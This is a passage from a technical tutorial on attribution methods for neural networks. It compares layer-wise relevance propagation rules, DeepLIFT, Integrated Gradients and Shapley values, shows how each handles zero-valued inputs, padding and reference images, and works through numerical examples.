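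This calculation only makes sense in the first layer, where the inputs are pixels, which can be negative after preprocessing. A ReLU neuron cannot output −0.5, so in a hidden layer the nearest root may be a state that the network cannot reach. The theory also requires a neuron with zero activation to have zero relevance, but if input 4 were a hidden neuron, it would have to pass on a relevance of 1.5 even though its own inputs had not activated it. For deep networks, Montavon and colleagues therefore use z-plus in every layer except the first, where they allow w-squared or the box rule.

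The w-squared shares are the same for every picture, much as in older methods that ranked a network's input variables by the size of their weights. The map still varies between pictures because the relevance arriving from the layer above varies. But within a patch, the shares don't depend on whether a pixel belongs to a stroke or the background. Montavon and colleagues saw the effect in their handwritten-digit test, where the w-squared maps were blurred and not perfectly aligned with the digits.

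Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used w-squared so that relevance could reach every pixel. They explained the moves of networks that play Atari video games and take four successive screen images of 84 by 84 pixels as input. Black has the value 0 in these images, so the black background would otherwise have received no relevance. They applied w-squared in the lowest layer and z-plus in the upper layers.

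In the game Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a successful strategy is to dig a tunnel and trap the ball above the wall. Once the network had dug its tunnel, the maps showed lasting positive relevance above the bricks, even while the ball was below them. Lapuschkin and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was using the strategy. A contribution-based rule in the first layer would have assigned no relevance to the black pixels in that area.

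The cloud needs careful interpretation, though, because W-squared can credit black pixels with the effect of a bias. A first-layer neuron that sees only black pixels has a sum equal to its bias, so it can be active only if that bias is positive. Crediting the pixels is defensible, since a ball entering the patch could change the neuron's activation, but the map does not show whether a pixel is relevant for what is there or for what is absent.

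LRP is still used for such agents. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used it as their main method for tracking which objects a network relies on during training. They add up the relevance inside each labelled object and use the same frames throughout, so any change must come from the weights. However, a contribution-based first layer gives zero-valued pixels a score of zero at every stage of training, so fixed frames would not help with an object drawn in such pixels. Their comparison with gradient and perturbation methods is a better safeguard, because both can give a zero-valued pixel a nonzero score.

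### Known bounds on the pixels

Unlike the w-squared rule, the box rule accounts for the lower and upper bounds on pixel values. The nearest root may lie outside these bounds and correspond to no real picture. Montavon and colleagues therefore search along a straight line from the actual input to the one that gives the neuron its lowest value, in which every pixel with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every pixel with a negative weight is at its upper bound. If biases are zero or negative, the neuron outputs zero at that end, so there must be a root on the line.

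In the example, with bounds of 0 and 2, the worst values for inputs 1 to 4 are 0, 0, 2 and 0. The root lies halfway to these values, at 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 0, where the sum is 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. Inputs 1 and 2 fall by 1 and 0.5 to reach the root, so they score 1 and 0.5. Input 3 rises by 0.5 and has a weight of −1, so it also scores 0.5. The rule credits input 3 because it lowered the output by less than it could have. Input 4 is already at its worst value, so it receives nothing.

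An input of 0 can still receive relevance under this rule. If the weight of input 4 were −3 instead of 3, its worst value would be 2, and it would receive 60% of the relevance at its actual value of 0. The scores also depend on the bounds. With a lower bound of −1, as might apply after preprocessing, an input of 0 is no longer at the bottom of its range. The five scores become 0.67, 0.44, 0.22, 0.67 and 0, so input 4 receives as much as input 1.

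In the handwritten-digit test, where pixel values ran from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, the box rule's maps were still blurred, but they covered the digits completely and lined up with them. For the larger networks CaffeNet and GoogleNet, Montavon and colleagues used the box rule in the first layer and z-plus above it. In one of their pictures, the relevance lies on both sides of a volcano's outline. They consider this consistent with edge detection, which requires both sides of an edge.

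The rule's scores are never negative, so inputs 1 and 3 both score positive even though input 1 supported the output and input 3 opposed it. Each score measures how much more the input contributed to the neuron than it would have at its worst allowed value. Input 3 therefore gets its credit from a comparison with a brighter pixel that was not in the picture. The next section discusses how to choose such a reference.

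### Equal shares

The Flat rule treats every contribution as 1, so each input receives the neuron's relevance divided by the number of inputs. In the example, each input receives 0.4, whether it raised the output, lowered it, had an activation of zero or had a weight of zero.

The idea goes back to classifiers that were not neural networks. In 2015, Bach and colleagues also applied LRP to "bag of words" models, which compute fixed descriptions of many small image regions and count how often each type of region occurs. These descriptions do not always show which pixels were responsible for which parts of the description. Without further information about their structure, Bach and colleagues divided a region's relevance equally among the pixels it covered.

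Bach and colleagues had a reason to credit zeros in the same models. A type of region absent from a picture has a count of zero, but the classifier may compare that count with the nonzero count of a training picture, and the difference affects the score. They divided the relevance of these zero counts equally among all the picture's regions, because it would otherwise have been lost.

In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) deliberately divided relevance equally in convolutional networks. Below a chosen layer, they replaced the weights with equal ones, so that only a neuron's receptive field, the part of the picture it draws on, determined where its relevance went. This produces coarser maps. In their view, a fine map shows which local cues the classifier uses, while a coarse one shows where those cues are in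 the picture. They suggest that a pathologist might use a coarse map to find malignant tissue in a large image and a fine one to verify the finding. They compared the two kinds of map by eye and did not measure whether the coarse maps are more faithful.

The flat rule does not rank the pixels inside a patch. The reasoning is that a first-layer neuron represents a small pattern, such as an edge, that belongs to the patch as a whole. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) argue that the rule carries the relevance of more abstract features down through their receptive fields without transforming it further. They also note that it is invariant to translations in the input domain, so the flat shares stay the same if preprocessing adds a constant to every pixel and the biases compensate, even though the contributions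 change.

The flat rule moves credit only a short distance if the patch is small. With a 3 by 3 filter, one flat layer can move it by at most one pixel in each direction, though the distance grows with each further layer that uses the rule. This defence doesn't extend to fully connected layers, where every neuron's receptive field is the whole grid below, so equal shares give no information about location. Both papers describe the flat rule as unsuitable there, and Bach and colleagues suggest w-squared as a possible substitute.

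### What counts as a connection

Flat divides by the number of inputs to a neuron, which depends partly on whether links with zero weight are included. Input 5 of the example has a weight of zero. Deleting its link wouldn't change the network's output for any picture, but it would leave four inputs instead of five and raise their shares from 0.4 to 0.5. Adding a zero-weight link to the unconnected sixth neuron would instead lower all the shares to 0.33.

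In a convolution the effect is far larger. A neuron with a 3 by 3 filter on a single-channel picture of 224 by 224 pixels has nine inputs, and the flat rule gives each of them 1/9 of the neuron's relevance. If the same layer is written as a fully connected one, using the matrix from the first section in which nearly all entries are zero, the neuron has 50,176 inputs and each receives 1/50,176. For a relevance of 2, that is 0.00004 for every pixel in the picture, compared with 0.22 for each of the nine pixels in the patch. The same happens to every other neuron in the layer, so the map is uniform whatever the picture shows. The classifier is the same in both cases, and both maps would pass a conservation check.

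The other rules give the same result for both versions of the layer, because a zero weight makes q_ij zero under w-squared and the box rule, and makes the contribution zero under the rules of the last section. Flat needs a convention for which positions to count, and the usual one is to count every position the filter covers, even where the trained weight is zero. This suits an ordinary convolution, where exact zeros are rare, but is questionable once pruning has removed many of the weights.

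### Zeros around the border

The usual convention is incomplete at the edge of the image. Many networks surround their input with a border of zeros, called padding, so that the filter can be centred on the outermost pixels and the output stays the same size as the input. When a 3 by 3 filter is centred on a corner pixel, four of its nine positions are real pixels and five are padding.

Contribution-based rules give the padding nothing, since its activation is zero. Under Flat, the result depends on whether padded positions count as inputs. If they do, a corner neuron with relevance 2 gives 0.22 to each of its four real pixels, and the remaining 1.11 goes to the padding, which breaks conservation. If they do not, each real pixel receives 0.5, so border pixels receive more from these neurons than an interior pixel would.

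Whether the padding is counted matters little in a large grid but more in a small one. If every neuron had the same relevance, counting the padding would lose about 0.6% of the total relevance in a 224 by 224 grid and 9.3% in a 14 by 14 grid, the size in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16.

W-squared has the same problem, except that the amount of credit lost depends on the weights that fall on the padding. The box rule avoids the problem if both bounds are set to zero at padded positions, as they should be, because those positions can only hold zero. Their q is then zero as well. Applying the pixel bounds to the padding would instead give it credit for not being brighter or darker, although it could never have been either.

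Padding can still influence a classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a network that recognised aeroplanes partly from a different kind of padding, added to the photographs to make them square. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and changing how it was made strongly affected the network's output. Because that padding was part of the input, a map could show it. The zeros inside a convolutional layer have no pixels of their own, so if a network uses them to detect the border, their credit is either lost or assigned to neighbouring pixels.

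### Two axioms

One way to decide whether some of these results are wrong or only different is to set conditions that any attribution method should meet. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed several such axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and two of them apply directly to zeros.

The dummy axiom, also called Sensitivity(b), requires that an input receive no credit if the network's output does not depend on it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that an input's score must be zero if the function's derivative with respect to that input is zero everywhere. Because the derivative must be zero everywhere, input 4 is not a dummy. It is inactive in the example but would affect the output if it were active, so w-squared can credit it without violating the axiom. Input 5 is a dummy, but flat gives it 0.4, so flat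 violates the axiom in a network with a single neuron. Every other rule discussed so far satisfies the axiom in that network.

In deeper networks, a rule can give nothing to zero-valued connections and still violate the axiom. Suppose one hidden neuron computes ReLU(x1), two more each compute ReLU(x2), and the output adds the first two and subtracts the third. The two copies of ReLU(x2) cancel, so the output never depends on x2. With both inputs at 1, LRP-0 gives the hidden neurons 1, 1 and −1, so x1 receives 1 and x2 receives 0. The z-plus rule ignores the negative connection and splits the relevance equally between the first two neurons, so each input receives 0.5, even though x2 is a dummy and the rule treats no single connection unusually.

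The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks with the same output for every input to have the same attributions. The z-plus rule also violates this axiom in the example, since a network with only the first hidden neuron computes the same function and gives x1 all the credit. The flat rule violates it too, because deleting a zero-weight connection changes the shares it assigns.

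That change does not affect w-squared scores, but rescaling a hidden neuron does. Multiplying all the incoming weights and the bias of a ReLU neuron by 3 triples its activation, and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the network's function unchanged. If input 4 is a hidden neuron, this lowers its weight in the example from 3 to 1, and the w-squared scores change from 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 1.5 and 0 to 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Contributions do not change, because the larger activation makes up for the smaller weight. The first layer's inputs are pixels, which cannot be rescaled in this way, and this is one more reason to use w-squared only there.

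Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that LRP in general violates implementation invariance. Their example compares two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

These are equal for all inputs, and both give 1 at x1 = 3 and x2 = 1. If the proportional rule leaves biases out of the denominator, x1 and x2 receive 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. If it includes them, x1 and x2 receive 3 and −1 in both networks, and the biases receive the remaining −1. The networks must agree here because LRP-0 with biases counted equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves point out that gradients do not depend on the implementation. The objection is therefore valid for many LRP rules but not for this version of LRP-0, whose maps are often the noisiest.

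The argument for counting a violation of the axiom against a rule is that attribution divides credit for the output among the inputs, a task that doesn't involve the network's internal design. Training might also produce either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd if the explanation depended on which. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) assumes the axiom in its own framework but acknowledges that methods that depend on the implementation are possible. A user who wants to know how a particular network arrived at its answer may well want such a method. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

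That defence works better for z-plus than for flat. The network with two cancelling neurons performs steps that the simpler network does not, which is some reason for a method that traces the steps to treat the two networks differently. A link with a weight of zero adds nothing to any step, so when flat changes its shares because of such a link, the change reflects how the network is written down.

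### Why alpha-beta is unstable among zeros

Zeros can also make a rule unstable even when it gives them no credit. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, applied LRP to networks whose input is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as links. They found the alpha-beta rule "quite unstable" for any nonzero β when the inputs or weights contained zeros, and used an epsilon rule instead. Both contained many zeros, because one-hot encoding represents a category, such as an atom's type, by a single 1 among zeros, and the L1 regularization they used pushes weights towards zero during training.

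They report this in a brief remark without measurements. Judging from the formula, it probably happens because the rule totals positive and negative contributions separately, and either total can be empty. If signs were random, a neuron with 27 nonzero contributions would have no negative ones in about 1 case in 134 million, while a neuron with three would have none in 1 case in 8.

When a neuron has no positive or no negative contributions, the share for that sign is 0/0, and software needs a convention to avoid failing. Bach and colleagues treat 0/0 as 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron without negative contributions then passes on twice its relevance, as the last section described. The result is worse when a neuron has no positive contributions and only a positive bias keeps it active. If the rule leaves the bias out, a relevance of 2 becomes a total of −2 among the inputs.

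The convention also creates a jump. Suppose a neuron has relevance 2 and contributions of 2, 1 and 0. The first two inputs receive 2.67 and 1.33, and the third receives 0. If the third contribution changes to −0.0001, its input receives −2, and the total falls from 4 to 2. A tiny change in one weight or activation can therefore change an input's relevance by as much as the neuron's own relevance. Exact zeros are uncommon among ordinary pixels but normal in one-hot data.

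The z-plus rule has no negative total, but its positive total can also be zero. Montavon and colleagues show that this is harmless if no bias is positive, because a neuron without positive contributions then outputs zero and has no relevance to pass on. Real networks do have positive biases, so in their tests on CaffeNet and GoogleNet they added each positive bias to the denominator as if it were another input, which let it absorb its share of the relevance.

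Baldassarre and Azizpour also encoded yes-or-no features as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, to help relevance reach the inputs in a test problem where a disease spreads through a network of people. A person who is not sick then has an activation of −1 and can receive credit for being healthy. When one such person caught the disease from a neighbour, LRP gave positive relevance to the neighbour's sickness and negative relevance to the person's own initial health.

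The same change works for input 4 of the example if it is a yes-or-no feature with the value 0. Encoding "no" as −1 halves the input's weight to 1.5 and adds 1.5 to the bias, so the output stays at 2. But input 4 now contributes −1.5, and its LRP-0 score is also −1.5. Whether an absent feature receives credit under a contribution-based rule therefore depends on the number used to encode absence.

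## Rules that compare the image with a reference

Contribution-based rules treat zero as the absence of a feature, which is why the encoding of "no" mattered in the last example. Other methods let the user decide what absence means. The user picks a reference, such as a black or blurred image, and the method divides the difference between the class score for the picture and the class score for the reference:

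sum over i of R_i = f(x) − f(x′)

The attributions from these methods sum to f(x) − f(x′), where f is the logit of the chosen class, x is the image and x′ is the reference. LRP aims to make them sum to f(x) instead. The two totals are equal only if the reference has a logit of zero.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced, works backwards through the layers like LRP. It first runs the reference through the network and records each neuron's activation a_i′ and sum z_j′. The class neuron then starts with relevance f(x) − f(x′), and the Rescale rule passes it down in proportion to how much each input changed the neuron's sum:

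R_i = sum over j of (w_ij (a_i − a_i′) / (z_j − z_j′)) R_j

The shares add up to one. The bias appears in the sums for both the image and the reference, so it cancels and receives no share. If the two sums are nearly equal, the rule uses the gradient instead of the ratio to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

Comparing the image with a reference helps where the gradient at the image is uninformative. For example, a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, but both gradients are zero, so gradient times input gives each input a score of 0. Rescale, with a reference of zero, gives each input 0.5. Rescale also removes jumps at a threshold. For a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, with −10 going to the bias. With the same reference, Rescale gives x scores of 0 and 0.01.

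Rescale can still hide an input that matters. The smaller of two positive inputs equals x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, Rescale gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, although the output would be 0 without either. DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, therefore adds up the changes that raised the neuron's sum (Δ⁺) and those that lowered it (Δ⁻) separately. It credits the first group with

Δy⁺ = ½ [ReLU(z′ + Δ⁺) − ReLU(z′)] + ½ [ReLU(z′ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − ReLU(z′ + Δ⁻)]

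which is the group's average effect when it acts before the other group and after it. Swapping the signs gives Δy⁻, and the two add up to the change in the neuron's activation. Within each group, inputs share the credit in proportion to the changes they caused. In the example, x1 and x2 now receive 0.5 each.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on a convolutional network for handwritten digits by erasing up to 157 of the 784 pixels to turn one digit into another. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel worked better than erasing those chosen with the other methods, including Rescale. But on simulated DNA sequences, the scores were less noisy when they used RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers. RevealCancel can give credit to changes that never activated the neuron, and in a layer that detects small patterns such changes may be noise.

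### Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed along with their axioms, needs no rule for individual layers. It blends the reference gradually into the picture and averages the ordinary gradient over all the blends:

R_i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), because integrating a function's slope along a path gives its total change. Usually, 20 to 300 blends are enough to come within 5% of the exact integral.

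Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance, since gradients depend only on the function, but DeepLIFT does not. For the two equivalent networks in the last section, at x1 = 3 and x2 = 1 with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

The scores would add up to the same total along any other path from the reference to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by its symmetry. It is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the image and the reference.

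The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over many paths instead. It starts from the reference, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's score is its average effect over all possible orders:

R_i = sum over S of (|S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!) × [f(x with S and i switched) − f(x with S switched)]

where n is the number of inputs and S runs over all sets of inputs that exclude i. Each order conserves f(x) − f(x′), so the average does too. The cost is prohibitive for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, and a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the network.

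Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can draw values for absent inputs from those that are likely given the inputs present, instead of using fixed reference values. This avoids unrealistic images, but it requires a model of how pixels depend on one another and generally gives different scores.

In the example layer, where the activations were 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1 and the weights 1, 1, −1, 3 and 0, the methods compare as follows:

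| Method | Reference | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, Integrated Gradients | all 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| RevealCancel | all 0 | 1.67 | 0.83 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | all 0 | 1.83 | 0.83 | −0.67 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All four methods | all 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −2 |

With a reference of zero, Rescale and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions as LRP-0. RevealCancel and the Shapley value give input 3 a smaller penalty because it has no effect on the output when it is added before the others, since ReLU already holds the neuron at zero.

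Changing the reference matters more than changing the method. If the reference sets all inputs to 1, the neuron's reference output is 4, so the methods now divide a fall of 2 among the inputs. Input 4 receives −3 for being inactive, and input 2 no longer receives any credit.

### Inputs that match the reference

Input 2 scores zero in the last row because its activation equals its reference value. Rescale and Integrated Gradients multiply each input's score by the difference between these two values, and the Shapley value is zero because switching the input from one to the other changes nothing. With a black reference, black pixels therefore score zero even if the class depends on them.

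For example, the vertical-edge filter in the last section subtracted three black pixels with values of 0 from three bright ones with values of 2 to give 6. A black reference gives 2 to each bright pixel and nothing to the black ones. A white reference, with all values at 2, gives 2 to each black pixel and nothing to the bright ones. A mid-grey reference gives 1 to each of the six pixels, as the w-squared and box rules did. The neuron outputs 0 for all three references, so the total is 6 each time and a conservation check would not distinguish them.

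Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show that a black reference gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph. They also imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a value of 0, a reference of 0 would give blood sugar no importance, although that value would be fatal.

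A reference is supposed to represent missing features, which should not receive credit, so there is a reason to give no credit to pixels that match it. With a black reference, however, this treats the black pixels of a whale the same way as black pixels where nothing is present.

The result also depends on the path from the reference to the image. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) explain in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that a pixel with the same value in both gets no credit if every pixel moves only from its reference value towards its actual value, but it can get credit if the path changes it and then restores it. This can happen in one existing method, which starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it.

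### Shifting the pixel scale

Gradient times input has no reference setting, but it behaves as if the reference were zero, because it multiplies the gradient by x_i, which is the difference between x_i and zero. The colour that zero represents depends on the preprocessing. It is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or the average colour of the training pictures if preprocessing subtracts that average.

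Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the consequences on handwritten digits with a three-layer fully connected network. They made a second network whose inputs ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. Both networks had the same weights and gave the same prediction for every digit. The plain gradient was also the same, but gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero produced different maps for the two networks.

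The example layer behaves the same way. Subtracting 1 from every input and adding a bias of 4 leaves its output at 2. Gradient times input then changes from 2, 1, −1, 0 and 0 to 1, 0, 0, −3 and 0, which are the scores for a reference of all ones.

Integrated Gradients passed this test when the reference was the darkest value in the data, because that value shifted with the digits. It failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every input and again corrected the biases. The checkerboard then appeared in the maps, although it did not affect the network's output. The researchers also showed that a suitable shift could make a map display a hand-drawn cat.

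For Integrated Gradients, though, the second failure occurs because the reference stays uniform after a checkerboard is added to the inputs. Adding the same checkerboard to the reference would correct this, because every difference and gradient, and therefore the map, would stay the same. Gradient times input cannot be corrected this way because its reference is always zero.

### Joint effects

References also make it possible to separate what an input does alone from what it does together with others. Consider

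f = x1 x2 + x1

at x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, with a reference of (0, 0). The output is 8 for the input and 0 for the reference, so there is 8 to divide.

Gradient times input uses the slopes at the input, which are x2 + 1 = 4 and x1 = 2. Multiplying them by the input values gives 8 and 6, a total of 14. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the line (2α, 3α). The slope for x1 is 3α + 1, which averages 2.5, and the slope for x2 is 2α, which averages 1. The scores are 2 × 2.5 = 5 and 3 × 1 = 3.

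The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders of switching. Switching x1 first raises the output from 0 to 2, and x2 then adds 6. Switching x2 first changes nothing, and x1 then adds 8. The average contributions are again 5 for x1 and 3 for x2.

The term x1 alone contributes 2, and the product, which depends on both inputs, contributes 6. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value split the 6 equally between the inputs, whereas gradient times input credits each input with the full 6, counting it twice. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient times input scores add up to the logit, so this surplus does not occur, but it can in other networks.

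Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, turn this kind of bookkeeping into a general framework. They expand the network's output in a Taylor series around the reference b, with slopes and higher derivatives taken there. They then sort the terms by the inputs that appear in them:

f(x) = f(b) + sum over i of ψ(i) + sum over S of J(S)

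The independent effect ψ(i) is the sum of the terms in which only input i differs from its reference. For a set S of two or more inputs, the joint effect J(S) is the sum of the terms that involve every input in S and no others. In the example, ψ(1) = 2, ψ(2) = 0 and J(1, 2) = 6. An attribution method is then a choice of weights for dividing these effects among the inputs.

ReLU networks have kinks, so a Taylor series cannot represent them exactly, and Deng and colleagues use a smooth approximation of ReLU for the theory. Joint effects can also be defined without derivatives. For two inputs, the joint effect is the output with both switched from their reference values to their image values, minus the outputs with each switched alone, plus the output for the reference. In the example, this gives 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6.

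### Three principles of fair allocation

From this decomposition, Deng and colleagues derive three requirements. A method should account for nearly all of the series (low approximation error). It should give each effect only to the inputs that produce it (no unrelated allocation). And the shares of each effect should add up to exactly that effect (complete allocation). Their verdicts on the fourteen methods include these violations:

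| Principle | Methods that violate it |
|---|---|
| Low approximation error | Gradient times input, epsilon rule, Grad-CAM |
| No unrelated allocation | Alpha-beta, z-plus, patch occlusion |
| Complete allocation | Single-pixel occlusion, patch occlusion, prediction difference |

Grad-CAM weights the channels of a convolutional layer by their average gradients. Occlusion replaces a pixel or patch with its reference value and records how much the score falls. Prediction difference averages this fall over many replacement values.

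Six methods satisfy all three principles: Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value, both DeepLIFT rules, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many references, and DeepSHAP computes Shapley values one layer at a time.

The example layer shows why z-plus fails. Before ReLU, the neuron's sum is 2 + 1 − 1, and the −1 comes from input 3. The z-plus rule gives input 3 a score of zero and reduces the scores of inputs 1 and 2 to a total of 2, so their scores include input 3's effect. Single-pixel occlusion fails because it counts joint effects more than once. For x1 x2 + x1, it gives x1 a score of 8 and x2 a score of 6, the same as gradient times input.

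That match points to a problem with one of Deng and colleagues' verdicts. They treat gradient times input as keeping only the first-order terms of the series, but those terms use the slopes at the reference, which would give 2 and 0 in the example. Gradient times input uses the slopes at the picture instead, and in this example it violates complete allocation, a principle they say it satisfies.

The approval of DeepLIFT is also limited because the proofs for propagation rules cover one layer at a time. If a larger network subtracts the second of the two equivalent networks from the first, its output is always zero, so there are no effects to allocate. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule still gives −0.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2.

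In experiments, methods that satisfied all three principles were usually better at predicting how the output would respond to perturbations, and on average they located objects slightly better. Deng and colleagues caution that satisfying the principles does not make a method ideal.

The principles don't specify how to split a joint effect between inputs. For x1 x2 + x1, scores of 2 and 6 would satisfy them, and so would 5 and 3. Even the approved methods can split credit differently. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, and the reference is zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

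When a term multiplies inputs together, Integrated Gradients divides its credit among them in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. For x1² x2 + x1 x2² at x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, Integrated Gradients assigns 7 to x1 and 5 to x2, while the Shapley value assigns 6 to each. Deng and colleagues argue that Integrated Gradients therefore tends to favour bright pixels and that the Shapley value may suit images better.

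The principles also apply only after a reference has been chosen. If the reference for x1 x2 + x1 is (0, 3) instead of (0, 0), x1 receives 8 and x2 receives nothing. If it is (2, 0), x1 receives nothing and x2 receives 6. Both allocations are fair for every effect.

### Choosing a reference

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a score near zero and contains no signal, and they suggest a black image for object recognition. The reference must contain no signal because a slightly altered picture of a microscope can also score zero for "elephant", and a map that used it as the reference would reflect the alteration. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the condition on the score and allows any image as a reference, as long as users read the map as explaining the difference from that image. This is consistent with the mathematics, but users must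 then decide which difference is worth explaining.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that black or grey patches, which may look empty to people, carry information for a trained network, so a neutral reference has to depend on the model. For medical scans, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues against black, blurred and noisy references because they are unlike any real scan. It favours counterfactual references, which are plausible versions of the same scan without the finding.

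Sturmfels and colleagues compared several reference images and found no clear winner. Using a blurred copy of the picture keeps its overall colours but gives more credit to fine detail, because blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. The image that differs most from the picture matches none of its pixels, but it contains a lot of information about the picture. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, but averaging over many noise images corrects this.

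The choice of reference can have a large effect on test results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet images, using a score that combines the results of removing and inserting the top-ranked pixels. The score was 0.16 with an all-zero reference, 0.27 with the mean colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the image.

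Kavak and Wachinger found a similar effect across three image collections and two networks, one convolutional and one a transformer. In their pixel-flipping test, the average probability of the correct class (lower is better) was 0.26 for a black reference, 0.13 for one image of random noise and 0.09 for an average over sixteen noise images. Using one noise image took no more gradient steps than using the black one. The noise references also improved class sensitivity, with the similarity between maps for two different classes falling from 0.61 with the black reference to 0.53 with one noise image and 0.40 with sixteen.

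Part of this advantage may come from the test, which filled removed pixels with the mean colour of the training pictures. The noise was centred on mid-grey, which is usually closer to that colour than black is. In the comparison by Sturmfels and colleagues, a blurred reference likewise did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

A black pixel receives no credit when the reference is black. Averaging scores over many noise references does not entirely remove this blind spot. For a linear neuron, the average score equals the score for the average reference, which is roughly mid-grey, so a mid-grey pixel would receive almost no credit.

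## Rules that pass credit to only a few inputs

Most of the rules described so far give some credit to nearly every input that raised a neuron's sum. A neuron with a 3 by 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs, so after a few layers its relevance can reach every pixel that affects it. Sparse rules limit this spread by restricting which inputs can receive credit during the backward pass. The five-input example layer can show how this works if we treat its inputs as hidden neurons, since most of these methods make an exception for pixels.

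### The winner of a pooling layer

The oldest sparse rule in LRP, described in the first section, gives all of a max-pooling neuron's relevance to the largest activation in its patch. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), which explains text classifiers, uses this winner-take-all rule, as do Lapuschkin and colleagues.

These rules need a convention for inputs that tie for the maximum. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework* (2025), which estimates how long a machine will keep working, pools over time steps and divides the relevance equally among all steps that share the maximum. With this convention, a patch with activations 4, 4, 1 and 0 and a total relevance of 8 gets relevances of 4, 4, 0 and 0. Without a convention, the split would depend on the order in which the software searches the patch.

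There are also options between this rule and the proportional division that Montavon and colleagues preferred. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) rewrites older kinds of classifier as networks with pooling layers and gives their pooling rule a "stiffness" setting, β. A large β sends everything to the winner, and a small one spreads the relevance almost evenly. Shares proportional to exp(β a_i) behave in this way. For activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a relevance of 8, they give:

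| β | Activation 4 | Activation 3 | Activation 1 | Activation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.57 | 2.05 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At low β, even the silent input receives credit, which it never does under the proportional rule.

### Following the largest contribution

Huber, Schiller and André (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, extended the winner-take-all idea to weighted connections. Under their argmax rule, each neuron passes all its relevance to the input with the largest contribution:

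R_i = sum of R_j over every neuron j whose largest contribution is z_ij

In the example layer, the rule assigns the inputs relevances of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0. It conserves relevance and has no setting to tune. Because each neuron passes its relevance to a single input, the number of neurons with relevance cannot grow from layer to layer toward the image.

However, the rule can credit an input that contributed nothing. Suppose a neuron's three inputs contribute −1, 0 and −2 and its bias is 4, so its output is 1. The second input receives all the credit because its contribution of 0 is the largest.

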